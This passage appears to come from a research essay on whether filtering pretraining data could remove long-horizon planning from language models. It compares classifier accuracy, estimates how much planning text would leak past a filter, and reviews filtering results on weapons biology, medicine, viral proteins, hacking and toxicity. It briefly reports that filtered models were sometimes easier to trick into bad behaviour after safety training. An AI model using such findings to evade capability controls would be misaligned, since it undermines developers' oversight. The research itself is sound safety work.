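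A developer could improve on this by writing stricter rules, which is the aim of the rubric for planning text. Stricter rules make labels more consistent, but partly by leaving out hard cases, such as passages where a character's purpose becomes clear only from later events. A model may still learn to plan from those passages.

### Training a cheap classifier

A large language model with a good prompt is an accurate classifier, but running it over a whole corpus takes a lot of compute. Running a model over a token is usually estimated to take about two arithmetic operations per parameter, and training on it about six. A classifier with *p* parameters that scans the whole corpus therefore uses about *p* / (3*P*) of the compute needed to train a model with *P* parameters. For a classifier of 0.4 billion parameters and a model of 70 billion, that is about 0.2 percent. If the classifier were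 as large as the model, the scan would use a third as much compute as the training.

Chen and colleagues compared six methods, ranging from a list of forbidden names to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions. Sonnet scored highest, with an F1 of 0.96, but was too expensive to run on the whole corpus. They instead used a much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, that scored 0.94.

They also tried the two together. A model trained on text filtered this way did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered text, although the combination should have improved the filtering. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web documents differed from the synthetic ones in their test, and that a prompt may not capture a subtle definition of harm as well as labelled examples do. A planning classifier is likely to have the same problem. A model asked to write a test passage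 that contains planning will probably write an obvious one, so a classifier that passes the test may still miss subtler cases such as Mina's.

Rathi and Radford found that a small classifier can beat a larger one if it has been trained on suitable text. They started with ModernBERT-large, a general-purpose model with 395 million parameters, which reached an F1 of 0.812 on their test set. They then trained pairs of small language models, one predicting text from left to right and the other from right to left, and fitted a linear classifier to their combined output. Words on both sides of a token matter because "virus", for example, can be a medical or a computing term. A pair of models with 61 million parameters each reached an F1 of 0.880. Adding medical papers to the training text and using a 224-million-parameter version raised it to 0.894.

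Half of the training text for the final version came from PubMed, an archive of biomedical papers. No comparable archive exists for embedded planning. A developer could train a small model on strategy books and project documents instead, but that would mostly improve its grasp of planning as a subject.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) rebuilt the medical filter with different tools, which gives some idea of how well such scores carry over to other setups. A language model labelled 50,000 random pages from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and its labels had an F1 of 0.89 against 300 documents they had labelled by hand. The low-compute document classifier they trained on the model's labels reached 0.78.

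| Classifier | Target | Test documents | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI, keyword list alone | Weapons-related biology | Papers and web pages | 0.61 |
| Chen and colleagues, large prompted model | Weapons | Written by a model | 0.96 |
| Chen and colleagues, small fine-tuned model | Weapons | Written by a model | 0.94 |
| Rathi and Radford, tokens | Medicine | Educational web pages | 0.894 |
| Rathi and Radford, documents | Medicine | Educational web pages | 0.941 |
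| Glarou and Jaggi, documents | Medicine | Educational web pages | 0.78 |

The two document classifiers for medicine differed in their labels, training data and underlying models, so we can't attribute the gap between 0.94 and 0.78 to any single cause. Still, it shows that a careful team can score much lower than another on nearly the same task. Because planning is such a vague target, it is more sensible to expect 0.78 than 0.94, and even 0.78 may be optimistic.

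### Whole documents or single tokens

Removing whole documents is simpler, but it wastes text when the target content is scattered across many documents. According to Rathi and Radford's classifier, only about 23 percent of documents in their corpus contained no medical tokens, and 37 percent were more than a tenth medical. Removing the 18 percent of documents that their document classifier flagged would discard as much non-medical text as medical text, and would still leave the medical sentences in the other documents.

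Planning is probably scattered even more widely, which seems to favour token filtering. Rathi and Radford tested two kinds. In loss masking, the flagged tokens stay in the context, but the model isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces the tokens with a placeholder, so the model can't use them as context. Masking keeps the surrounding text coherent, but the model may learn something about the filtered subject from context.

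It is much harder to decide which tokens to flag in Mina's story than in medical text, where the choice is fairly clear, because "ladder", "shed" and "climbed" are all ordinary words. The planning is in the relation between them, since Mina moves the ladder to climb the shed. If the filter removed only the sentence about the ladder, the girl would be unable to reach her kite in one sentence and able to reach it in the next. A model that learned to predict the second event from the first would be practising the inference that the filter was meant to prevent. Removing the entire episode would avoid this, but that is closer to document filtering.

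A sparse autoencoder may not help much here. Some latents probably activate on instructions or deadlines, but a latent for actions that prepare for later ones would have to activate on almost any verb in the right context. Rathi and Radford caution that autoencoders trained on small models may lack the variety of latents needed for harder subjects.

They did find a cheaper substitute, which was to have a language model label whole sentences or documents and give every token the label of the text around it. The resulting token classifiers were only slightly worse, and the filters built from them still worked, though somewhat less well as models grew. A developer could therefore apply the rubric to passages of up to 200 words and train a token classifier on the results. It is an open question whether the classifier would learn to pick out the planning within a passage, as it did with medicine,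 because the words that express a plan mostly don't recur across passages the way medical words do.

### Setting a threshold when the labels are wrong

A classifier gives each text a score, and the developer removes texts that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall but reduces precision. EleutherAI set it at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, which removed even some documents that the classifier rated as almost certainly harmless. This took out about 5 percent of the mid-training documents. Rathi and Radford mostly used the threshold that gave the highest F1. Glarou and Jaggi used a high threshold because they were picking documents to train the model actively against medical text, where false positives do extra damage. They accepted a recall of only 0.51 to get a precision of 0.94.

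Rathi and Radford also measured how much labelling errors matter. Even their best token classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11 percent of tokens. They flipped a growing share of its labels at random and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the corpus filtered with each set of labels. Flipping 5 percent of the labels raises the error rate from 11 to about 15 percent. They measured each filter's strength by how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as the filtered model did. The first few extra errors weakened the filter a great deal, and later ones made less difference.

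They found two ways to cope with poor labels. One was to set the threshold very low, so that the filter removed nearly all the medical text along with much of the rest. A large enough model could still learn other subjects from what remained, although it did somewhat worse on all of them. This approach is less attractive for planning, because a broad definition of planning would remove a large part of the corpus even if the classifier made no errors.

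The other way was to train a stronger classifier on a weaker one's labels. Rathi and Radford labeled some text with a classifier built on a 13-million-parameter model, then used those labels to train one built on their 224-million-parameter model. The stronger classifier was better than the weaker one at classifying tokens but worse at classifying documents. This gives a developer with unreliable planning labels another reason to prefer token filtering.

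Random flips are also an easier test than a planning filter would face. If a filter misses 5 percent of target text at random, 5 percent of each kind of planning text remains. A real classifier's mistakes would be concentrated in the kinds of text it handles worst. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens with the usual 1.9 percent share of creative writing, fiction fills 190 billion tokens. If the corpus held 1.5 trillion planning tokens, a filter with 95 percent recall would miss 75 billion, all of which could be fiction. A model trained on the filtered corpus would then still have about two-fifths of the original fiction to learn planning from, despite the high average recall. A developer should therefore measure recall separately for manuals, fiction, forum threads and other formats.

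Measuring the classifier's recall, the share of planning text it catches, takes a lot of hand labelling. If 15 percent of a random sample of 300 documents is planning text, only 45 documents can be used to measure recall. If the classifier catches 95 percent of those, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way. The true recall could be 90 percent or 98 percent, and a classifier with 90 percent recall would miss five times as much planning text as one with 98 percent.

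### Scanning the corpus

EleutherAI avoided running its classifier on most documents by checking them against a keyword list first. To build the list, a language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 of the worrying papers, then checked that each term was relevant to biological risk on its own. The team kept a term only if those papers accounted for at least 40 percent of its appearances in the expert-sorted collection. The final list had 6,178 terms, such as "phlebovirus" and "T4 DNA ligase". Any document with at least two of them went to the classifier, a fine-tuned version of ModernBERT-large, and the other 91.6 percent of the pretraining corpus passed without further checks.

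The full process, including producing the labels, took less than one percent of the compute used for training. Language models used about two-thirds of that to write and label examples. The scan took little compute because looking up words doesn't require a neural network.

On the test set that included web pages, the keyword list caught 98 percent of the target documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were targets. EleutherAI used the list alone to filter the pretraining text for its two main filtered models, and used the classifier only on the mid-training mixture for one of them. Much of the published success of filtering therefore comes from a list of rare words.

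Planning has no distinctive vocabulary. "Strategy" and "deadline" appear in sports reports and advertisements, and the words that link the steps of a plan, such as "first", "so that" and "instead", appear everywhere. None would pass a test like EleutherAI's 40 percent rule. Planning can also continue after its usual wording disappears. When Gandhi and colleagues trained a small model on number puzzles, it began by writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later in training, it tried one solution after another without comment until it found the right one. Without a word list to narrow down the text first, a developer would have to run the classifier on all of it. That is affordable, but the developer would also lose a first stage that misses almost nothing.

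Long documents are also a problem because classifiers can process only a limited amount of text at once. EleutherAI's classifier could take in 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words, so the team split longer documents into chunks and removed a document if any chunk scored above the threshold. Glarou and Jaggi instead averaged the representations of all the chunks and scored the average.

Both methods work for medicine, since a chunk from the middle of a medical paper is still recognisably medical. In a political memoir, the author may decide to run for office on page 3, befriend a newspaper owner on page 40 and collect the endorsement on page 200, so no single chunk contains both the goal and the steps. The first method would flag the book only if some chunk contained a smaller plan, and in the second, pages of anecdote would dilute any signal. The longer a plan's horizon, the further apart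 its parts tend to be, so a classifier that works in chunks is likely to miss more of the long-horizon planning that the filter is meant to remove.

A developer could have a larger model summarise each long document and then classify the summary. This would be too expensive for a whole corpus but might be practical for books and long reports, if the summaries preserved how the steps of a plan connect.

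### How much planning text would leak

Suppose that a developer overcomes these difficulties and builds a classifier that catches 95 percent of planning text and wrongly flags only 5 percent of everything else. If *s* is the share of planning text in the corpus, the share that is left in the filtered corpus is

0.05*s* / (0.05*s* + 0.95(1 − *s*)).

The table applies this to a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, using three assumed shares of planning text within the range of estimates for the different definitions. It assumes that the filter works on individual tokens or on documents that consist entirely of planning text.

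| Planning share before filtering | Planning text that leaks | Innocent text lost | Corpus left | Planning share after filtering | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 billion | 490 billion | 9.32 trillion | 0.1% | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| 15% | 75 billion | 425 billion | 8.15 trillion | 0.9% | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 250 billion | 250 billion | 5 trillion | 5% | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The classifier's error rate is the same in every row, but its F1 ranges from 0.43 to 0.95. A score from a test set that is half planning documents would therefore be a poor guide to performance on a corpus with few of them. If the target is narrow, most of the text the filter removes falls outside it. With a broad target, only a small share of the removed text is removed by mistake, but the filter removes half the corpus and a twentieth of what remains is still planning text.

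The false-positive rate depends on which documents are used for the test. EleutherAI's figures imply that its keyword list wrongly flagged about 70 percent of the harmless documents in its test set, many of which were biology papers or pages containing listed terms. It flagged only 8.4 percent of all documents in the pretraining corpus. Text that resembles planning, such as chronologies, explanations and accounts of what people did next, makes up a large part of the web, unlike harmless text that resembles weapons biology, so a false-positive rate of 5 percent would be hard to achieve for planning.

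A weaker classifier would miss much more planning text. If planning makes up 15 percent of the corpus and precision and recall are both 0.78, which gives the F1 that Glarou and Jaggi reached for medicine, the filter would miss 330 billion planning tokens. These would make up 3.9 percent of the remaining text, over four times the share in the table.

Models have learned from much smaller amounts of text than these. Gandhi and colleagues used 8.3 million tokens rich in planning habits to change how much a model gained from reinforcement learning, and the 75 billion tokens in the middle row are about 9,000 times that. The comparison is imperfect, because they trained on those tokens all together shortly before reinforcement learning, while leaked text would be spread thinly through pretraining. But thinly spread text can still teach a model something. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked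 up some basic French, though OpenAI trained it on English documents with only the occasional French phrase.

The calculation also counts only text labeled as planning. Rathi and Radford note that their classifier detects text containing medical knowledge, which is only a proxy for text that makes a model better at medicine, and that some influential text may contain no such knowledge. They suggest that developers might instead estimate each text's effect on the ability itself and filter on that. For planning, the proxy could be a poor one. A proof that nobody labels as planning may still train a model to work backwards from a goal, and the table would not count it as leakage.

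## What filters have removed so far

A classifier is useful only if filtering with it changes the resulting models. Four teams have tested this for factual subjects by comparing models trained on filtered and unfiltered data. In each case, the filtered models did worse on the subject the developers wanted to remove (the target domain) and about as well on everything they wanted to keep (the retained domain). Attempts to remove skills and behaviours have had weaker or more mixed results, and planning resembles a skill at least as much as it resembles a body of facts.

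### Weapons knowledge

Chen and colleagues tested their weapons filter on a model they describe only as medium-sized. The model trained on unfiltered text correctly answered 33.7 percent of multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a public test of weapons-related knowledge, compared with 30.8 percent for the model trained on filtered text.

They call this drop of 2.9 percentage points a 33 percent relative reduction. A model that knew nothing would still get about 25 percent by guessing, so only the part of a score above 25 is evidence of knowledge. The share of that part that the filtered model kept is

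(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67,

which means it lost about a third. Each score has a margin of error of 0.4 points. If those are standard errors, the true loss could be anywhere from about 22 to 44 percent. At the same threshold, the team found no significant drop in general knowledge, chemistry and biology, mathematics, code or prose.

The unfiltered model in this experiment knew little about weapons, so the filter had little knowledge to remove. EleutherAI trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, and its unfiltered model did better on the biology questions from the same test. EleutherAI compared two filters that differed only in mid-training, where the strong filter used only the keyword list while the weak one also used the classifier. The strong filter removed nearly twice as many documents.

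EleutherAI also found that models could answer many of the questions without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent. When the team showed three language models only the possible answers, all three chose correctly for 405 questions. The team removed those questions and kept the other 868. It also made a harder version of the test in which the model never sees the possible answers together. For this version, the team measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, adjusting for length.

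| Training data | Multiple choice, guessable questions removed | Each answer scored separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The study's well-known near-chance scores come from the harder version. By Chen and colleagues' formula, the strong filter removed all of the model's measurable knowledge on that version but only 42 percent on the multiple-choice version. The weak filter removed 84 percent on the harder version and 50 percent on the multiple-choice version. The models may have learned general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions, which help only when the options appear together. On the 405 guessable questions, the filtered models still scored 49 and 57 percent.

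A multiple-choice test of planning could have the same weakness. A model that can't plan a merger may still recognise the most sensible of four next steps, so the test could make a planning filter seem less effective than it is.

The general scores barely changed under the strong filter. The average rose by almost two points under the weak filter, mostly because of a seven-point gain on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Some of that rise may be ordinary variation between training runs. EleutherAI trained its models only until the unfiltered one passed 50 percent on the full set of biology questions, so they were less capable than other open models of their size.

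### Medicine and the 7,000-fold slowdown

The largest effect that anyone has reported comes from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, after filtering out medicine by token or by document. Their main measure, the compute slowdown, works as follows:

1. Measure how badly a filtered model predicts medical papers. This is its loss, and a higher loss means worse predictions.
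2. Train unfiltered models of several sizes and plot their loss on the same papers against the compute used to train them.
3. Find the point on that curve where an unfiltered model has the same loss as the filtered one.
4. Divide the compute used to train the filtered model by the compute at that point.

For the largest model, removing tokens caused a slowdown of over 7,000-fold, compared with about 30-fold for removing documents. An unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the compute could therefore predict medical papers as well as the token-filtered model did.

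Rathi and Radford increased training text roughly in proportion to model size, so compute grew with the square of the parameter count. A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore corresponds to a model about 84 times smaller. On medical papers, the token-filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters was about as good as an unfiltered one with some 20 million, and the document-filtered model was about as good as an unfiltered one with 330 million. Twenty million is well below the smallest size they trained, so the 7,000 appears to depend on extrapolating beyond their data and is safer to read as "thousands" than as an exact figure.

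Loss is also an indirect measure of ability. Rathi and Radford point out that one of their methods, loss masking, acts directly on the loss for medical words, which gives it an advantage on this measure. They therefore gave their largest models two sets of medical exam questions, and all the filtered models scored around chance. They also had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the models' answers to commonly searched health questions. It rated the token-filtered models' answers at least ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's, and about three or four times less relevant and coherent. One token-filtered model's answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

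Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, the subject closest to medicine, and had no visible effect on other sciences or the humanities. Document filtering did less damage to free-form answers about health but was nearly as effective as token filtering on the exams, even though its slowdown was over 200 times smaller. The size of a slowdown therefore doesn't directly show how much ability was lost. The document-filtering figure is more relevant to planning, since it is hard to say which words in a story express the plan.

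### Viral proteins

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested filtering on models that learn from proteins rather than text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the models learn by predicting amino acids hidden during training. The team, which includes researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Their narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans. Their widest removed all viral proteins and similar proteins from other organisms.

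Public databases record which organism each protein comes from, so the team hardly needed a classifier. The experiment shows what a filter can do with nearly perfect labels, which no planning filter would have.

At 650 million parameters, the unfiltered model gave the correct amino acid in a viral protein roughly 1.5 times the probability that the filtered models did. For non-viral proteins, the probabilities were almost the same. The researchers also had the models rank mutations by their effect on a protein and compared the rankings with laboratory measurements. At 3 billion parameters, filtering out all viral proteins lowered the average correlation by 0.124 across 31 viral experiments (1 is perfect agreement) and made no difference across 186 non-viral ones.

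The filter's effect grew with model size, as it had in Rathi and Radford's experiments, because the unfiltered models improved faster. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the unfiltered model's correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 and the filtered model's by 0.071. The filtered model was still getting better at the task the filter was meant to prevent it from learning. This matters for a planning filter because people worry about what a model can do, and a large filtered model might plan better than a small unfiltered one even if it plans much worse than an unfiltered model of its own size.

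The effect also varied widely between virus families, which the averages don't show. For retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, the correlation fell by 0.342, and the six retrovirus experiments account for just over half of the total decline. For the influenza family it fell by 0.018. The unfiltered models had predicted retrovirus proteins best, and in general the filter did more damage where the unfiltered model had been better. An average score on a planning test could similarly combine a large loss in negotiation with no loss in scheduling.

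Filtering harmed predictions of fitness (how well a virus functions) more than predictions of stability (how well a protein holds its shape). Maiwald and colleagues think some kinds of prediction carry over from non-viral proteins more easily than others. This makes sense, because the same physics keeps all proteins in shape, whereas a virus's success depends on details of its own biology. The distinction resembles the one between planning patterns, which a model can learn from almost any text, and planning knowledge, which is specific to certain tasks.

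Some knowledge may also survive a filter without showing up in ordinary tests. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Siegel and Henderson, 2025) describes experiments on Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. The experimenters looked for knowledge of those viruses in the model's internal representations and concluded that in some cases it "was never truly gone". They had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so they couldn't measure how much the filter had removed. The UK institute AISI, in its own summary of the protein study, calls filtering effective and selective but not necessarily durable, because further training can restore what was lost.

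### Hacking and bad behaviour

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, tried to remove a skill from Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. During development, it noticed that material on finding software vulnerabilities had got into the mid-training text and reinforcement learning tasks, and it removed this material from both, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in a controlled environment, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version trained without these measures.

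The filtered model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, which had scored 33 percent according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Without the filter, the new model would have scored 57.5 points higher than the old one. The filter removed about a sixth of that gain.

Moonshot wanted to keep the model's general coding skills and says it did. This probably limited what the filter could achieve. To find a vulnerability, a model has to read a program and work out what it will do with input its author didn't expect, which is also how a programmer finds an ordinary bug. Moonshot also didn't need a score near zero, because it only wanted to avoid releasing a model that would push hacking ability beyond what already existed.

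Filtering out toxic language targets what a model tends to do rather than what it knows how to do. Pratyush Maini and Kenneth Li each led a 2025 study that filtered toxic or otherwise harmful text out of pretraining data for models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. According to EleutherAI, both teams found that after safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. EleutherAI tested Maini's models further and found that the filtered versions were not consistently better at resisting attempts to retrain them.

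EleutherAI suggests that filtering can remove knowledge because facts are precise and come from a small share of the training documents. A model trained on no text about a particular virus can't describe how it mutates. Toxic behaviour doesn't require precise knowledge, and a model may even need some examples of it in training to learn what to avoid.

Rathi and Radford offer a related explanation. A model trained without medical text has rarely encountered medical words, so it can easily detect when a question falls outside its training data. A model trained without toxic text has still encountered nearly all the words used in insults, but in other contexts. The same is true of planning, which people mostly express in ordinary words.

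Google DeepMind researchers also reported in June 2026 that dropping examples from fine-tuning data often failed to remove a behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that filtering works better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

### Does knowledge really filter better than skill?

The table lists the main results. A model with no knowledge of hacking would score close to zero on Moonshot's test but about 25 percent on the multiple-choice tests.

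| Filter | Stage filtered | Model size (parameters) | Target domain | Retained domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, weapons | Pretraining | "Medium" | 33.7% to 30.8% | No significant drop |
| EleutherAI, strong filter, biological threats | Pretraining and mid-training | 6.9 billion | 43.0% to 35.4%, or 36.3% to 24.4% on the harder version | 56.0% to 55.5% |
| Rathi and Radford, token removal, medicine | Pretraining | 1.8 billion | Exam scores around chance | Slight loss in biology |
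| Maiwald and colleagues, all viral proteins | Pretraining | 3 billion | Correlation down by 0.124 | No change |
| Moonshot, hacking | Mid-training and reinforcement learning | About 3 trillion | 90.5% to 81.0% | Coding skills kept, according to Moonshot |

These figures fit the idea that filtering removes knowledge well and skill poorly, but they don't establish it, because the result depends heavily on how one compares the scores. Moonshot's filter lowered its target score by more than three times as many points as Chen and colleagues' weapons filter did. But as a share of what each model could do beyond guessing, Moonshot's filter removed about a tenth and the weapons filter removed a third. Moonshot's model also failed twice as often after filtering, in 19 percent of cases instead of 9.5, which sounds like a larger effect than a loss of one tenth.

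The stage of training is a serious confound. All the knowledge filters in the table removed material from pretraining data, while Moonshot removed it from later stages, so its model could already have learned a great deal about hacking from the web. EleutherAI's experiments don't show how much this matters, because all four of the combinations of stronger and weaker filters it tried covered both pretraining and mid-training, and none covered mid-training alone. The Google DeepMind finding has the same limitation, because it concerns fine-tuning, and a model may already have picked up the behaviour in pretraining.

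The models also differ in size, and Moonshot's has over 400 times as many parameters as EleutherAI's. If the effect of filtering kept growing with model size, Moonshot's filter should have had the largest effect, so size doesn't straightforwardly explain its weak result. But Rathi and Radford's trend stops at 1.8 billion parameters and Maiwald and colleagues' at 3 billion, far below Moonshot's 3 trillion. A much larger model may also be better at using the remaining text to work out what was removed.

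How thoroughly a filter removes its target can matter more than what the target is. Rathi and Radford removed the same subject from the same corpus in two ways, and one produced a 30-fold slowdown while the other produced a 7,000-fold slowdown. A weak result for a skill may therefore mean the filter missed a lot of relevant material. Knowledge filters can be weak too. Chen and colleagues' filter left two-thirds of their model's measurable weapons knowledge in place, although their classifier had done well on its own test set.

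The studies of toxic text also measured a different outcome. According to Rathi and Radford, earlier work found that models trained on less toxic text produce less of it but are harder to train to respond properly to toxic requests. A filter can thus reduce a behaviour at first and still make the model harder to control later. The knowledge filters might also have looked less successful if the researchers had judged them only by how models behaved after safety training.

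The protein study avoids most of these problems because it compares predictions of fitness and stability within a single model, so the filter, the stage and the model size are the same for both. The filter still damaged predictions of fitness more. This suggests that a filter's effect on an ability depends on whether a model can learn that ability from the remaining data. That would explain the broader pattern, since precise facts about a virus appear in few places, while the reasoning behind hacking appears in many kinds of ordinary code. But this is only one comparison, and the models were not trained on text.

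### Where planning falls

By EleutherAI's criteria, filtering suits targets that are precise and come from a small share of documents. Planning patterns are general habits that appear throughout the corpus, so they meet neither condition. The same is true of the coding skills that Moonshot kept, which probably supported much of the hacking that remained.

Planning knowledge is a better candidate. It includes fairly precise facts that most documents never mention, such as how a regulator handles a merger or how long a city takes to approve a building. The medical results suggest that removing such facts can impair more than recall. Rathi and Radford's filtered models scored around chance on an exam made up of clinical questions like those used to license doctors in the United States, which test whether someone can apply medical knowledge as well as remember it. A model without the relevant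 facts about regulators might also fail to plan a merger, however well it could reason.

That comparison has limits. The filtered models had 1.8 billion parameters and were probably poor at reasoning anyway, so they had little ability to make up for the missing facts. A more capable model could do more with the knowledge it still had. Facts about institutions are also less confined to texts on one subject than facts about drugs. News stories, court reports and novels all show how regulators and rivals behave, but a filter that sorts text by subject would not class most of them as planning text.

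Planning as a whole therefore seems closer to a skill than to knowledge, though there is little evidence for treating skills differently from knowledge. None of the experiments in the table removed a skill from pretraining data. Moonshot's result shows that a late, partial filter left most of a skill in place, but not what an early, thorough one would have done.

A small experiment might not answer that either. Rathi and Radford found that even their unfiltered models with fewer than 1.8 billion parameters did too poorly on medical exams to show whether filtering had worked, and Maiwald and colleagues found no significant effect on mutation predictions in models with fewer than 650 million parameters. Long-horizon planning is harder than either task. If a developer tested a planning filter on small models and found no difference, it could be because the unfiltered model couldn't plan either.

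## Whether removing the text would remove the ability

No one appears to have published a comparison between models trained with and without planning text. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025) came somewhat close but did not measure planning. It left out one source of pretraining text at a time, measured how well small models then predicted examples of code, mathematics and general knowledge, and concluded that general web text acts as a "glue" between the specialised sources.

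The closest evidence comes from small models trained on invented tasks and from attempts to trace a model's abilities back to its training text. It suggests that planning over many steps depends on training on long plans. But a model may need only a few of them, and it can learn part of the ability from text that no planning filter would flag.

### Training on short plans only

In *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, Tianyi Men and colleagues trained small models from scratch on nothing but a crafting game, so they knew every plan in each model's training data.

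In each task, the model gets a set of materials, including two to four useless ones, and has to combine them according to recipes to make a target item. It can't look up the recipes, so it must have learned them in training. In the alchemy version, for example, Crystalgrain and Glowfern make a Quartz Solution, which may be an ingredient of something else. There are also versions about farming and electronics.

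The researchers sorted tasks by the fewest steps needed to solve them. Short tasks needed one to five steps, middle tasks six to eight, and long tasks nine or more. They then trained models with 100 million parameters on different mixtures of worked solutions. Their main measure, pass@8, is the share of tasks a model solves at least once in eight attempts.

| Training data | Tokens from the longest group included | Short tasks solved | Middle tasks solved | Long tasks solved |
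|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks only | 100% | 93% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Short, 5% of middle | 3.0% | 94% | 52% | 1.3% |
| Short, 50% of middle | 22% | 94% | 55% | 1.5% |
| Short, all of middle | 37% | 98% | At least 88% | 2.7% |
| Short, all of middle, 5% of long | 1.5% | 91% | 47% | 11% |
| Short, all of middle, 50% of long | 12% | 99% | 90% | 79% |

The model trained only on short tasks had practised the individual steps but could not string many of them together. It failed on longer tasks far more often than an accumulation of small errors would predict. Averaged over all attempts, it succeeded on about 90 percent of short tasks, which took about three steps, so it made an error on roughly 3.5 percent of steps. At that rate it should have finished about 78 percent of seven-step tasks (0.965^7 ≈ 0.78), but it finished 0.4 percent of middle tasks. Some of the failures may have occurred because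 the model had to write longer trains of thought than any in its training data, which small models often struggle to do on any kind of task.

The 5 percent in the table is a share of the available middle-length or long plans. The paper's counts imply that it came to about 2,070 middle-length plans or 850 long ones, which made up 3.0 and 1.5 percent of the training text respectively. A filter that caught 95 percent of such plans would leave the same 5 percent. In the leakage calculation for a corpus that began with 15 percent planning text, the missed text made up a somewhat smaller share of what remained, 0.9 percent. The crafting models also trained on their data five to seven times, while developers usually train on most web text only once or a few times.

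These results offer some support for filtering. A model trained on about 300,000 short tasks learned almost nothing about longer ones. On the longest tasks, a model trained on 5 percent of the long plans did far worse than one trained on half of them. If real planning worked this way, a filter that removed 95 percent of long plans from the pretraining text would greatly reduce a model's ability to carry out the longest ones.

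The results on the middle tasks are more worrying for supporters of filtering. Training on about 2,000 plans raised success from under 1 percent to 52 percent, and ten times as many raised it only to 55 percent. A filter would therefore have to catch nearly all of these plans to keep a model from learning to make plans only somewhat longer than those it has already seen. On long tasks, the long data helped less than it first appears, because the model trained on 5 percent of it also had all the middle data, which alone had raised success to 2.7 percent.

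The exact percentages should be treated with caution because chance differences between training runs may be large. Success on middle-length tasks fell from at least 88 percent to 47 when a few long plans were added, even though the model still had all the middle-length examples. Using all the long data also did no better than using half. But chance is unlikely to explain the jump from 0.8 to 52 percent, since both models trained only on short tasks solved fewer than 1 percent of the middle-length ones.

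Models trained on solutions that worked through the recipes before each action also did much better than models trained on the actions alone. Averaged over all attempts, the difference was 9 points on short tasks, 39 on medium ones and 46 on long ones. In a real corpus, the most useful planning text may likewise be text that explains what each step achieves, such as a post-mortem, rather than a bare schedule.

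Success on medium-length and long tasks fell almost to zero when the examples mixed four styles of good solutions with eight styles of hasty, poorly chosen ones. People's real plans also contain many mistakes, so a model would probably learn less from web text that leaked through the filter than from the same amount of clean crafting plans.

However, a narrow filter would be less effective on a natural corpus than in the game. The model trained on short tasks had never seen a chain of nine dependent steps about anything, whereas a language model trained without strategy books would still see such chains in proofs, computer programs and repair guides. To come closest to the short-only model's training, a filter would have to remove every long sequence of goal-directed steps from the corpus, whatever its subject.

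### Planning habits and later reinforcement learning

A model does not have to plan well at the end of pretraining if reinforcement learning can teach it to plan afterwards. Gandhi and colleagues examined what reinforcement learning needs to succeed. They used Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

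Two models of the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, began with similarly low scores. After the same reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60 percent of puzzles and Llama about 30 percent. Qwen had shown more of the four planning habits from the start, especially checking results and backtracking. The researchers proposed that reinforcement learning strengthens only what already appears in a model's successful attempts.

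They tested this by giving Llama further next-token training on one of their two sets of rewritten mathematical web pages, each of 8.3 million tokens, and then the same reinforcement learning. Llama caught up with Qwen when trained on the set rich in planning habits, but improved only a little when trained on the set with few of them. The sets had the same size, format and general subject, so the habits are the most likely cause of the difference.

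The researchers also gave Llama solutions to Countdown puzzles. When the solutions showed the habits but reached wrong answers, Llama later did as well as when the answers were right. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length, Llama's score stayed at 30 to 35 percent.

Bad examples did damage in the crafting game, but their errors were of a different kind. They showed hasty choices at individual steps, while Gandhi and colleagues kept the checking and backtracking and changed only whether the solution succeeded. Gandhi and colleagues also went on to train their models with rewards for right answers. *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026), a paper on training agents to search the web, supports their finding. Adding failed searches to the successful ones raised an agent's score from 39.3 to 41.6 percent, probably because even a failed search can include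 sensible planning. With equal amounts of data, though, the agent learned more from successes alone than from a mixture. The memoir of someone who lost an election might teach planning in the same way as a failed search, so a filter can't safely ignore accounts of failure.

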